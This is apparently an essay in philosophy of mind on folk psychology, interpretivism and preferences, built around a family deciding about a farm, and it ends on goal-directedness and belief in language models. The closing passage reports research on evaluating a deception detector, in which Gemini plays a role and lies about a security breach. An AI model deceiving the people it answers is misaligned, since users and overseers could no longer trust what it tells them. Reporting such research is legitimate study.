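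Churchland's case for eliminativism is easiest to make with a descriptivist theory of reference. On that theory, "belief" and "desire" refer to whatever fits folk psychology's description of them, so if nothing in the brain fits, they refer to nothing. This argument works only if the description includes claims about the brain. *In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit 1990) argues that folk psychology is a purely functional theory, which describes a state by what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour results. Jackson and Pettit accept that any theory can be badly wrong, and say that this one is wrong about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. But they think the evidence that it is right about people is "peculiarly strong", because we have watched people fit it all our lives.

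On a causal-historical theory of reference, people can refer to a thing even if nearly everything they believe about it is false. Ancient astronomers who took the stars for lamps were still talking about stars. "Desire" could therefore have a referent even if folk psychology is mostly false. But the theory doesn't settle whether people originally named the pattern or whatever produces it. If they named what produces it, "desire" may turn out to be like "jade", which jewellers went on selling after they found out that the word covers two different minerals.

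Stich, once a leading eliminativist, later decided that his own argument had depended on a theory of reference, and he no longer found the argument convincing. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery et al. 2009), which Stich co-wrote, argues that philosophers should give up such arguments, because theories of reference rely on people's intuitions about what words refer to in particular cases, and these intuitions vary between cultures and between individuals. This is as much a problem for the rescue as for eliminativism, because the rescue's first premise is also a claim about reference.

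The children can make some progress without a theory of reference by asking what they would still care about after hearing the neuroscientists' news. I suspect most of them would still care whether a sale would horrify their mother. But one of them might sincerely say that he only cared because he thought there was a separate item in her head. Then his value would have lost its referent, and interpretivists could only offer him a similar one.

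A value about preferences could refer to something other than the pattern. The alternatives differ in the conditions under which the value would refer to nothing.

| What the value is about | What would leave it without a referent |
|---|---|
| How Ruth is disposed to behave | The apparent pattern is a coincidence, or somebody else is producing it |
| Whatever state plays the role of wanting the farm kept | No state, and no combination of states, plays that role |
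| Whatever people first named when they began to talk of wants | There was nothing there to name |
| What Ruth would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly | Nothing settles what she would want |
| How Ruth would feel about a sale | She has no feelings |

### What a brain scan could still show

The rescue's fourth premise is too strong. Ruth's wish consists partly in what she would do in situations that have never come up, and a scan could change our minds about what she would do. It might show that she has been rehearsing her speeches about the farm and plans to sell as soon as the price rises. The scan would then reveal a different pattern from the one her children thought they saw. They would also have reason to doubt that the wish was hers if the scan showed that her brain worked by remote control or from a list of stored replies.

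So the premise should be narrower. Finding nothing in Ruth's brain that matches her wish doesn't show that she lacks the pattern, though some other findings might.

Something a little like the farm case has happened in neuroscience. Many researchers think the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, represents how much an animal values each of its options. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes some of the evidence. Cells there respond to a smell the animal associates with a certain juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of it. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), this area and its neighbours in people track the value of things as different as money, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenery.

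*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that animals went on choosing between goods as before when researchers inactivated the part of the area nearest the middle of the brain. The result gave no reason to doubt that the animals had preferences, because their choices were the evidence of what they preferred. It counted against a theory about where the brain represents those preferences, though other parts of the area may still be involved. The research also suggests that real brains are unlikely to be as blank as Ruth's is in the story, although an animal's taste for juice is much simpler than a wish about a farm.

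### Are wants steady enough to respect?

The third premise assumes that people's behaviour forms a pattern of the right kind, and some psychologists have doubted this. The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- **The safer bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
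- **The riskier bet:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the first bet returns $3.95 and the second $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 students (73 per cent) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students who reversed had also rated their preferences as strong, so they weren't just indifferent.

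Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. They have no such starting point when they compare two bets.

The students in that experiment knew that they wouldn't play the bets, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated it in a Las Vegas casino with 44 people who gambled their own money. When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher in 185 of 229 cases (81 per cent). López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, still found reversals 19 per cent of the time among people who kept a written record of their answers and could say that they were indifferent.

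These results violate what *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (2012) calls *procedure invariance*, the principle that people's preferences shouldn't depend on how we measure them. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, one student had chosen the safer of two bets on all three occasions, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Somebody could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy that from him for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the cycle could repeat.

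This student's behaviour has a pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they ran the experiments, and he repeated his three times. We predict him best by interpreting him as favouring one bet when choosing and the other when pricing. His wants exist, but he has no single ranking of the bets, so there may be no answer to which one he wants more.

Like him, Ruth might say that she would rather keep the farm than have the money, and then, if asked for her lowest price, name less than the buyer has already offered. But the two bets in each pair were worth almost the same, and the researchers designed them to produce reversals. If everything else Ruth said and did suggested that she wanted to keep the farm, the children could reasonably treat the low price as a poor guess about money.

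Even a firm wish may not fit into one complete ranking of everything. *Local Choices* (2018) repeats an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone takes an apple from a fruit basket but leaves it if it is the last one. We could say that she wants an apple and also wants to be polite. But she might take the last apple if she remembers that her companions dislike apples, and such complications are endless. *Local Choices* therefore doubts that people have preferences that hold in every context. Ruth's children don't need to find preferences that general, because they only want to know about the farm.

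### The improvising mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that nobody has ever acted on inner beliefs or desires, any more than evil spirits have possessed anyone. He compares people with Anna Karenina. Readers can explain at once why she threw herself under the train, although she is fictional and has no mind that could make their explanations correct. Chater thinks that if a real Anna had survived, she would have invented her own explanations in much the same way.

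If this is true, it is a serious problem for Fodor's view and for anybody whose values are about hidden inner wishes. It is a much smaller problem for the interpretivist rescue, because Chater also thinks that an improvising brain tries to stay "in character". It fits each new thought and action to earlier ones, as judges decide a new case by reinterpreting old ones. Judges have no hidden code to consult, but contract law still exists, and lawyers can often predict how a case will go. Ruth's wish could be real in the same way. Bekinschtein (2018), reviewing the book, liked the idea of improvisation but not the claim that people have no desires, and one can accept the first without the second.

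Improvised preferences can also become stronger over time. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) proposes that after each choice people adjust their preferences to make that choice more likely next time. In a simulation, this process alone produced strong preferences, without any outside reward. Sixty years of choosing the farm could therefore have given Ruth a firm wish to keep it, even if she first stayed by accident.

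Chater's view matters more when her past gives little guidance. If the children ask about something she has never considered, she may invent an answer on the spot. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that another person can influence what she invents.

### What she would want if she thought it through

One way to deal with confused or changeable wishes is to respect what people would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well, which philosophers call their *idealised preferences*. This would help Ruth's children if, for example, she opposes a sale only because she wrongly believes that the buyer will bulldoze the house.

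Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something like this in 1971. Their third experiment used real payoffs, and afterwards they interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing how someone could repeatedly take their points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt.

For those two, thinking it through didn't produce a single ranking. It isn't clear that it revealed one in the other nine either, because the interviewers became more insistent the longer a student held out, and some students may have given in. Idealised preferences work best where one missing fact would change someone's mind whoever supplied it, as with Ruth and the bulldozers. If Anne could talk her mother into one view and Anne's brother could talk her into the opposite, nothing settles what Ruth would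 want on reflection.

This approach also faces the question about neurons. What Ruth would want after learning more is a fact about how she is disposed to respond, so it depends on the kind of pattern interpretivists already rely on.

### Acting on an unsettled wish

Even if nothing settles whether Anne or her brother is right about why Ruth keeps the farm, a value about her preferences still has a referent. Both interpretations count against accepting this buyer's offer, so the children can act on that overlap.

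If a lawyer then found a way to sell without a quarrel, the two interpretations would lead to different decisions, and no fact about Ruth would determine what respecting her required. The children could ask her and let her answer settle the matter, look for an arrangement that fits both interpretations, such as leasing the fields, or decide on other grounds, such as how badly they need the money. They wouldn't be overriding her wish on this point, because she wouldn't yet have one.

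When different ways of asking produce different answers, López-Pérez and Spiegelman suggest considering which answer is most relevant to the problem at hand. If the student with the two bets is about to play one, it makes sense to give him the one he chose. But this is a judgement about what his answers are for, and it doesn't follow from the fact that the word "preference" still refers to something.

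### Adding up every preference

Someone could try to avoid Wei Dai's crisis by stating the value in terms of physics from the start. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does this for *preference utilitarianism*, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Oesterheld begins with a grid of cells like the Game of Life, which doesn't come with the list of agents and their wants that economists usually begin with.

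A *structure*, *s*, is any finite set of cells in a particular state at a particular time. A *utility function*, *u*, gives a score to every possible history of the whole grid. To find out how far *u* represents what *s* wants, Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*)

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen *s*. *P*(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before we look at *s*, and Oesterheld suggests treating simpler goals as more plausible. If many other structures would have served *u* just as well, the agent is less likely to have chosen *s*, so *s* is weaker evidence for *u*. To calculate the welfare of *s*, we take the score that each utility function assigns to the actual history, weight it by *P*(*u* | *s*), and add up the results.

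Suppose that only two goals are possible, keeping the farm and selling it, and that they are equally plausible in advance. If an agent who wanted the farm kept would be four times as likely to have chosen a structure like Ruth as one who wanted it sold, keeping gets a weight of 80 per cent and selling gets 20. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Ruth's welfare is 0.8 if the farm stays in the family and 0.2 if it doesn't. Oesterheld's method therefore doesn't require choosing a single interpretation of her goals. But if both goals had a weight of 50 per cent, her welfare would be 0.5 either way, and her children couldn't use the formula to decide what to do with the farm.

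Oesterheld takes the assumption of rough rationality from Dennett, and says that a structure's "true intentions" don't really exist, because only the structure does. The interpretation lies entirely in the choice of probabilities, which Oesterheld calls ultimately subjective. The formula gives little weight to the idea that Ruth always acts against her own wishes, but only because it assumes that agents are roughly rational. Two people who chose different probabilities could disagree about her welfare, and the grid wouldn't show which of them was right.

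Oesterheld's total is the sum of the welfare of every structure at every moment. Rocks should make no difference to it, because the utility functions that best fit them give the same score to every history. But the sum separately counts Ruth, Ruth without her left hand, and Ruth together with her kettle. Nobody can compute this sum, even in principle, and Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate it.

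### Why should a pattern matter?

That worry applies to interpretivism in general. If wanting something is only a matter of having a certain pattern, and a thermostat has a simple version of it, it isn't clear why Ruth's wish should count and the thermostat's shouldn't. The blogger niplav (2023) argues that a purely behavioural test would attribute preferences to every physical system and imply that a system at rest has got what it wanted. Dennett's requirement that the attribution add predictive power excludes most of these systems, including the lectern in his own example. It helps less with evolution, which niplav considers enough like an agent to raise the question, though presumably nobody thinks we should spend resources copying DNA on its behalf.

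Ruth's pattern is far richer than a thermostat's, as interpretivists could reply, and this may be why her wish is about a farm while the thermostat's is hardly about anything. But richness doesn't obviously create a claim on other people. Anna Karenina's pattern is rich too, and no reader owes her anything. A pattern's being easy to identify doesn't help either, since a thermostat's goal may be easier to work out than Ruth's.

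A more natural answer is that Ruth would feel sick if the farm were sold, whereas a thermostat in a cold room feels nothing. Some people conclude that their values were about experience all along, and that preferences matter only because of how it feels to have them satisfied or frustrated. This explains why the thermostat doesn't count, but it doesn't avoid the ontological crisis, since pain was one of Wei Dai's own examples of something that has no label in physics. People may be surer that they feel pain than of any theory about it. Still, nobody can yet say which arrangements of particles amount to feeling sick, whereas Ruth's children can watch how she behaves.

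An account based on Ruth's experience also leaves out part of what the children care about. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if what the person wants is the case, whether or not she knows it or feels anything. Suppose the children secretly sold the farm and paid the new owner to pretend they still owned it until Ruth died. She would feel the same as if they had kept it, but most people would say her children had wronged her.

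It seems to me the children need both ideas. Ruth's capacity to mind helps explain why her wishes deserve respect when a thermostat's don't, and the pattern in her life determines what those wishes are. Interpretivism can explain how the pattern does this, whatever neuroscientists find. Someone who thinks only the pattern matters has to say how much pattern is enough for wishes to deserve respect, and Dennett's remark that there is no magic moment between the thermostat and the person makes any answer look arbitrary.

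## Measuring whether a system has goals

Even if no sharp line separates a thermostat from a person, we could look for a scale on which to place them. John McCarthy took a step towards one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when this tells us the same sort of thing about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy counted the three stances among Dennett's good ideas, but complained in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) that Dennett never made his ideas concrete enough. Several groups of researchers have since formulated the intentional stance mathematically.

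### Agent or device?

Suppose a yellow triangle moves around a maze that contains four coloured balloons. It may be trying to reach one of them, or only reacting to whatever is in front of it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses:

- **Device:** the triangle follows rules that link its last move and the square in front of it to its next move.
- **Agent:** the triangle usually makes the best move towards one of the balloons, and sometimes makes a mistake.

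Each hypothesis gives a probability to the moves we saw, averaged over all the possible rules or all the possible goals. If we start from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(agent | moves) = *P*(moves | agent) / [*P*(moves | agent) + *P*(moves | device)]

The scores below are −ln *P*(moves), so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference between them.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
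|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

The clumsy trip is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon it reached was hard to get to and simple reactions would rarely have led there. The last row shows a weakness in the method, which has to pick one of the two hypotheses even though neither predicts random moves at all well.

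The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.5, where lower is better. An agent with one fixed goal scored worse (92.1), but an agent that could switch goals scored much better (30.3).

Orseau and colleagues face a version of the problem of Nozick's Martians. If we judge descriptions only by their length, we can describe any agent as a device by including in the device's rules a program that works out the best action, which adds only a fixed length. The agent hypothesis could then never gain more than a fixed advantage, however long we watched. They suggest counting computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this result.

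### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour compared with random guessing. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each outcome a *utility*, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
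3. Choose the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For a single choice, step 2 makes the probability of each action proportional to *e*^(*βU*), where *U* is the action's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the mouse serves the goal. If *β* is zero, the mouse chooses at random. With *n* available actions, the score is the average of

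log₂ *P*(action) − log₂(1/*n*)

for the *β* that makes this average largest. MacDermott and colleagues call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best *β* is about 1.10, which predicts exactly that frequency, and the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per choice

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit per choice, and one that chose at random would score zero. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits per choice. Ten choices therefore provide about 5.3 bits of evidence, which favours the goal over chance by roughly 40 to 1. Dennett's frame B, which has 10 per cent noise, saves the same 0.53 bits per dot, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the bar code.

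Dennett's lectern has only one available action, so random guessing predicts its behavior perfectly, and the lectern scores log₂(1) = 0 for every goal. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that no system can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect.

A high score can mean either that the mouse wants the cheese or that it wants to avoid it. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, with a negative *β*. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would assume that creatures tend to get what they want, which we also need to assume when we interpret people.

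The score measures evidence that a system is trying to reach a goal, so it depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one test, a simulated walker crossed a windy grid beside a cliff, always by the best route. When the researchers widened its target from one square to four, the score for reaching the target fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function with the highest score, but we have to decide what that function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can say that it wants to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

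One of their theorems bears on whether Ruth keeps the farm for its own sake or to keep the peace. If her choices could affect the peace *only* through whether the family keeps the farm, she must score at least as high for keeping the farm as for keeping the peace, even if she wants the farm only as a means to peace.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few outcomes.

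### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, where searching looks the same as wandering. This objection is weak because the mouse scores zero for goal-directedness, and its wandering is in fact no evidence of what it wants.

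Their objection about detail is stronger. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in under an hour, and the same match could fit all three goals. They also point out that the method treats everything except one agent as part of the environment. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

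Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could agree and still call the fit objective, just as he held that people can choose to adopt the intentional stance but not whether it works. Researchers choose which goal to test and what counts as an action, and the mouse's behaviour then determines whether the score is 0.53 bits or zero.

### Consistent interpretations

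Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, don't compare predictions. They assume that we already know how a machine works, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything relevant.) An *interpretation map* matches each internal state with a set of probabilities about some imagined world. It has to meet two conditions:

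- When an input moves the machine into a new state, the new state's probabilities must be the ones Bayes' theorem gives for the old probabilities and that input.
- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action, given those probabilities and some reward that the interpreter has specified.

Suppose a robot mouse has a counter that starts at zero. The counter goes up by one when the robot smells cheese on the right and down by one when it smells cheese on the left. In the imagined world, the smell comes from the correct side three times out of four. We can then interpret a count of *n* as odds of 3ⁿ to 1 that the cheese is on the right, so a count of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, 1 means 75 per cent and 2 means 90 per cent. Each smell changes these odds exactly as Bayes' theorem requires.

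If the robot points right when the count is positive and left when it is negative, its choice is also the best one for a machine rewarded for pointing at cheese. The interpretation would fail if the counter reset every evening, because the robot's belief would return to 50 per cent without new evidence.

The robot's beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, so there may be no cheese. Nothing about the counter ties it to cheese in particular, a problem Dennett's simplest thermostat also had. Biehl and Virgo also require exact Bayesian reasoning, which people rarely manage.

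In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) look only at a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They interpret the system by describing a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world that responds to the system's actions and contains a success signal the system can't see. We treat the system as believing it is in this world and wanting success to happen at least once. McGregor and colleagues call this combination of belief and goal a *normative-epistemic state*. We may attribute it to the system if no other behaviour would make success more likely in that world.

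They prove that such attributions can continue over time. If a system's behaviour is optimal for one teleo-environment, its later behaviour will be optimal for an updated version. The update applies Bayes' theorem to everything the system has sensed and done, and to the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. They call this update *value-laden filtering*.

The extra assumption can have odd effects. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at once and landing in room X, and otherwise lands in room Y. The rooms look the same, but success requires the left lever in X and the right lever in Y. The machine should pull the right lever, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded and the lever doesn't matter. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y, although an outside observer would put the chance at 10 per cent.

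This result doesn't hold for every system with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always exits or never exits, he fails, but if he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a version of this puzzle to show that the best behaviour can be random, in which case value-laden filtering can fail.

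Consistency is a very weak test of whether something has goals. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any behaviour without randomness, there is a teleo-environment in which it is the only best behaviour. We can always imagine an environment where doing anything else makes success impossible. A lectern, for example, passes the test if we say it believes that moving would make success impossible.

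McGregor and colleagues take this to cast doubt on whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems, as Orseau and colleagues hoped it could. But a goal that lists every move is as long as a set of rules that does the same, so describing the system by that goal is no simpler. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework shows which attributions are possible but not which are better. Dennett needs a way to rank attributions, because he holds that people's beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation of their behaviour.

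### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

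0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this. The two chances change places. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right because of where that led.

The same method can separate ends from means. If we made the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it got cheese, it would stop caring how slippery the ice was, so it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese. We could run a similar test on Ruth by offering her a way to sell the farm without a quarrel.

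A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the device on in cold weather even if we replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process would adapt to a changed world but the finished program generally wouldn't.

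This excludes accidents like the rock more directly than a comparison of predictions does, because it depends on what a system would do and not only on what it has done. It also requires more of the investigator, who has to change the world and make sure that the system can find out. We can simply tell people about the change, and we can tell a language model by describing the new situation in its prompt, even after its training has finished.

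### Tests on language models

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 60 per cent of the time. It would score just 0.03 bits on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, even if it was trying as hard as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

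(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give a height of 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If the model reaches 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

They estimated eight models' abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower-building task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and models could measure them as often as they liked, with an error of around 10 per cent each time. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so.

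Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling it to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. All eight models are now outdated, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model that has learned to keep its answers short may be pursuing that goal instead.

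*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural evidence with evidence from inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square on grids with walls, presented as text. It chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, which had seven squares to a side, and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest, which had fifteen. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

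In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the useless key in only 17 per cent of runs. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, because fetching the key no longer had the same effect and the model mostly stopped doing it. But it didn't adapt completely, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

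They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The network identified around 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position. If we take the reconstruction as what the model believed, 82.5 per cent of its moves were the best available given those beliefs. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from false beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Ruth's question about the lane similarly makes sense once we know that she has mistaken the surveyor for a council man.

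The evidence for this is mixed, because the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstruction did. The reconstruction did better when the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the model and the goal, but this test was also easier to pass.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. This worked only when they changed every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves. Fodor would want to know whether it does before crediting the model with beliefs about the grid. On Dennett's definition, the model has those beliefs if attributing them to it is the best way to predict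 where it will go.

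## Do language models have beliefs and goals?

A grid with a goal square is a simple test because researchers can check every move. People more often meet language models in conversation, where they readily say that the model thinks a file is missing or wants to know which program they are using. Interpretivists hold that such remarks are literally true if beliefs and desires explain the model's behaviour well.

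Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should be accurate, powerful and tractable. It has *power* if it makes predictions in many different circumstances, and it is *tractable* if people can easily work out what it predicts. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is tractable but has no power, because we can't tell in advance when the apple will want to fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but a list of its stock replies predicts its output, including its blunders, better than attributing beliefs to it does.

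Modern language models are harder to dismiss as believers. Suppose we tell one that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like. It will probably answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has ordinary beliefs about professors. The method even works after some mistakes. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers contradicted one another on every subject, Lederman and Mahowald think interpretivists should conclude that it had no beliefs.

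Anyone with a copy of the model could also run it and see exactly what it writes, but, like Nozick's Martians, they would miss what the answers about Lu have in common.

### New names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald's version of this view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They begin by defending it, arguing that new sentences can borrow their meaning from human writing, as copies do. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare only because the original was. If a program changed the sentence to "Plato was born in 1564", it would be false but still meaningful, because both the name "Plato" and the sentence's structure came from people.

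It is harder to see what a model borrows when it invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and use it to state true facts about them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was later arrested and executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. A model could also draw a new picture with typed characters and name its parts, which wouldn't have existed before the model drew them.

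On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, the name must get its reference from someone else's intentions.

| Whose intention? | Why Lederman and Mahowald doubt it |
|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training also write meaningful text |
| The model's makers | They might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
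| The user | A random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, listeners could learn from it, but the frog wouldn't have used a word |

They conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions, but admit that a bibliotechnist could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. A less drastic reply is that the old words around the name pick out Robespierre, and the name stands for whoever fits them. But this reply still has to explain why the name stands for that person if nobody decided that it should.

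### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) separate two requirements for having beliefs and desires. A model needs inner states that represent the world, and it needs stable dispositions to act.

They find strong evidence of representation. In their main example, researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without describing the board or the rules. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs like the one that reconstructed the goal-square grid from a model's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had found no separate part for each piece of information in their much smaller network. Othello-GPT may not have separate parts either, but a probe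 can still identify the state of each square.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models have the right dispositions to act. A chatbot's outputs would have to be stable enough that the best explanation is that they are steps towards a goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can plan in this way, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this decisive. An agent that keeps trying different repairs until a program works would be better evidence of a goal than a chatbot that says it likes programming.

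*AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, reaches a bolder conclusion about *language agents*, programs that use a language model to choose actions and that store their memories and plans as text. Almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers, from dispositionalism to representationalism, suggest that language agents can have both. Robert Stalnaker's dispositionalism, for instance, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and this definition doesn't mention feelings. If getting what one wants is also enough to make one better off, such an agent could have wellbeing, though it is doubtful that we owe anything to a pattern without feeling.

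### The network, the conversation or the character

When a chatbot says it believes something, it is less clear what has the belief than when a person says so. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes two prompts that had quite different effects on Google's model Gemini.

In one prompt, Smith and colleagues cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. After prompts like this, Gemini nearly always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing. The other prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and the researchers then found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. "Pretend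 you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, so Gemini wasn't just staying in any role it was given. They think that telling Gemini it was Qwen may really have changed what it believed.

We could attribute the belief "I am Qwen" to at least three things:

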